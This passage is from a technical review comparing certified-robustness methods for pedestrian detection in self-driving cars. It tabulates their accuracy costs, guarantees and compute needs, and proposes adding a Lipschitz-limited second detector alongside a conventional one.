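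At a radius of 1, certified accuracy was up to 8% higher than with earlier Lipschitz networks. That comparison doesn't show how much clean accuracy such a network loses relative to a conventional one. The best evidence from street scenes is still LipSSD, which didn't include certificates.

### Which method suits a pedestrian detector?

None of these studies reports both clean and certified recall for pedestrians, so the second column of the table uses the nearest available measure.

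| Method | Effect on recall or accuracy | Guarantee | Computing cost | Driving evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector and two networks | 3.4 points lost on ImageNet at the lowest threshold | Only where the selector is certified too | Proofs for both parts | None |
| Detector that only adds | No recall lost, more false alarms | Against misses, not false alarms | One more detector | LiDAR version only |
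| Cost-sensitive training | At least 16 points lost on CIFAR-10 | Selected mistakes only | Similar to other certified training | None |
| Adaptive radius | 27 points lost on CIFAR-10 | Varies by image, may be zero | 3.3 times as long per training step as IBP | None |
| Proof over weather blends | Less precise steering from a smaller network | Average steering change only | Minutes, before driving | Two simulated roads |
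| Smoothing with a denoiser | A third of average precision lost on COCO | Probabilistic | Dozens to thousands of runs per image | None with a denoiser |
| Limited Lipschitz constant | 3 points lost on KITTI, without certificates | Deterministic, small radius | One run per image | Street-scene segmentation |

These methods can be combined, and a detector with a limited Lipschitz constant looks like the best candidate for the second detector that only adds boxes. It could produce a certificate for each image while the car is driving. Its lower recall would do no harm, because the conventional detector would still report everyone it reports now. Even if it could certify only 30% of pedestrians, an attack within its radius could hide at most 70% of them instead of all. LipSSD would need limits on the layers that position its boxes before it could fill this role.

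Whether the combination is worthwhile would depend on how many false alarms the second detector adds. Engineers could run both detectors on recorded street video, count the boxes the second one adds on empty road, and measure its certified recall at each confidence threshold. False alarms may rise quickly, since the smoothed YOLOv3 lost much of its precision for a small gain in certified recall.
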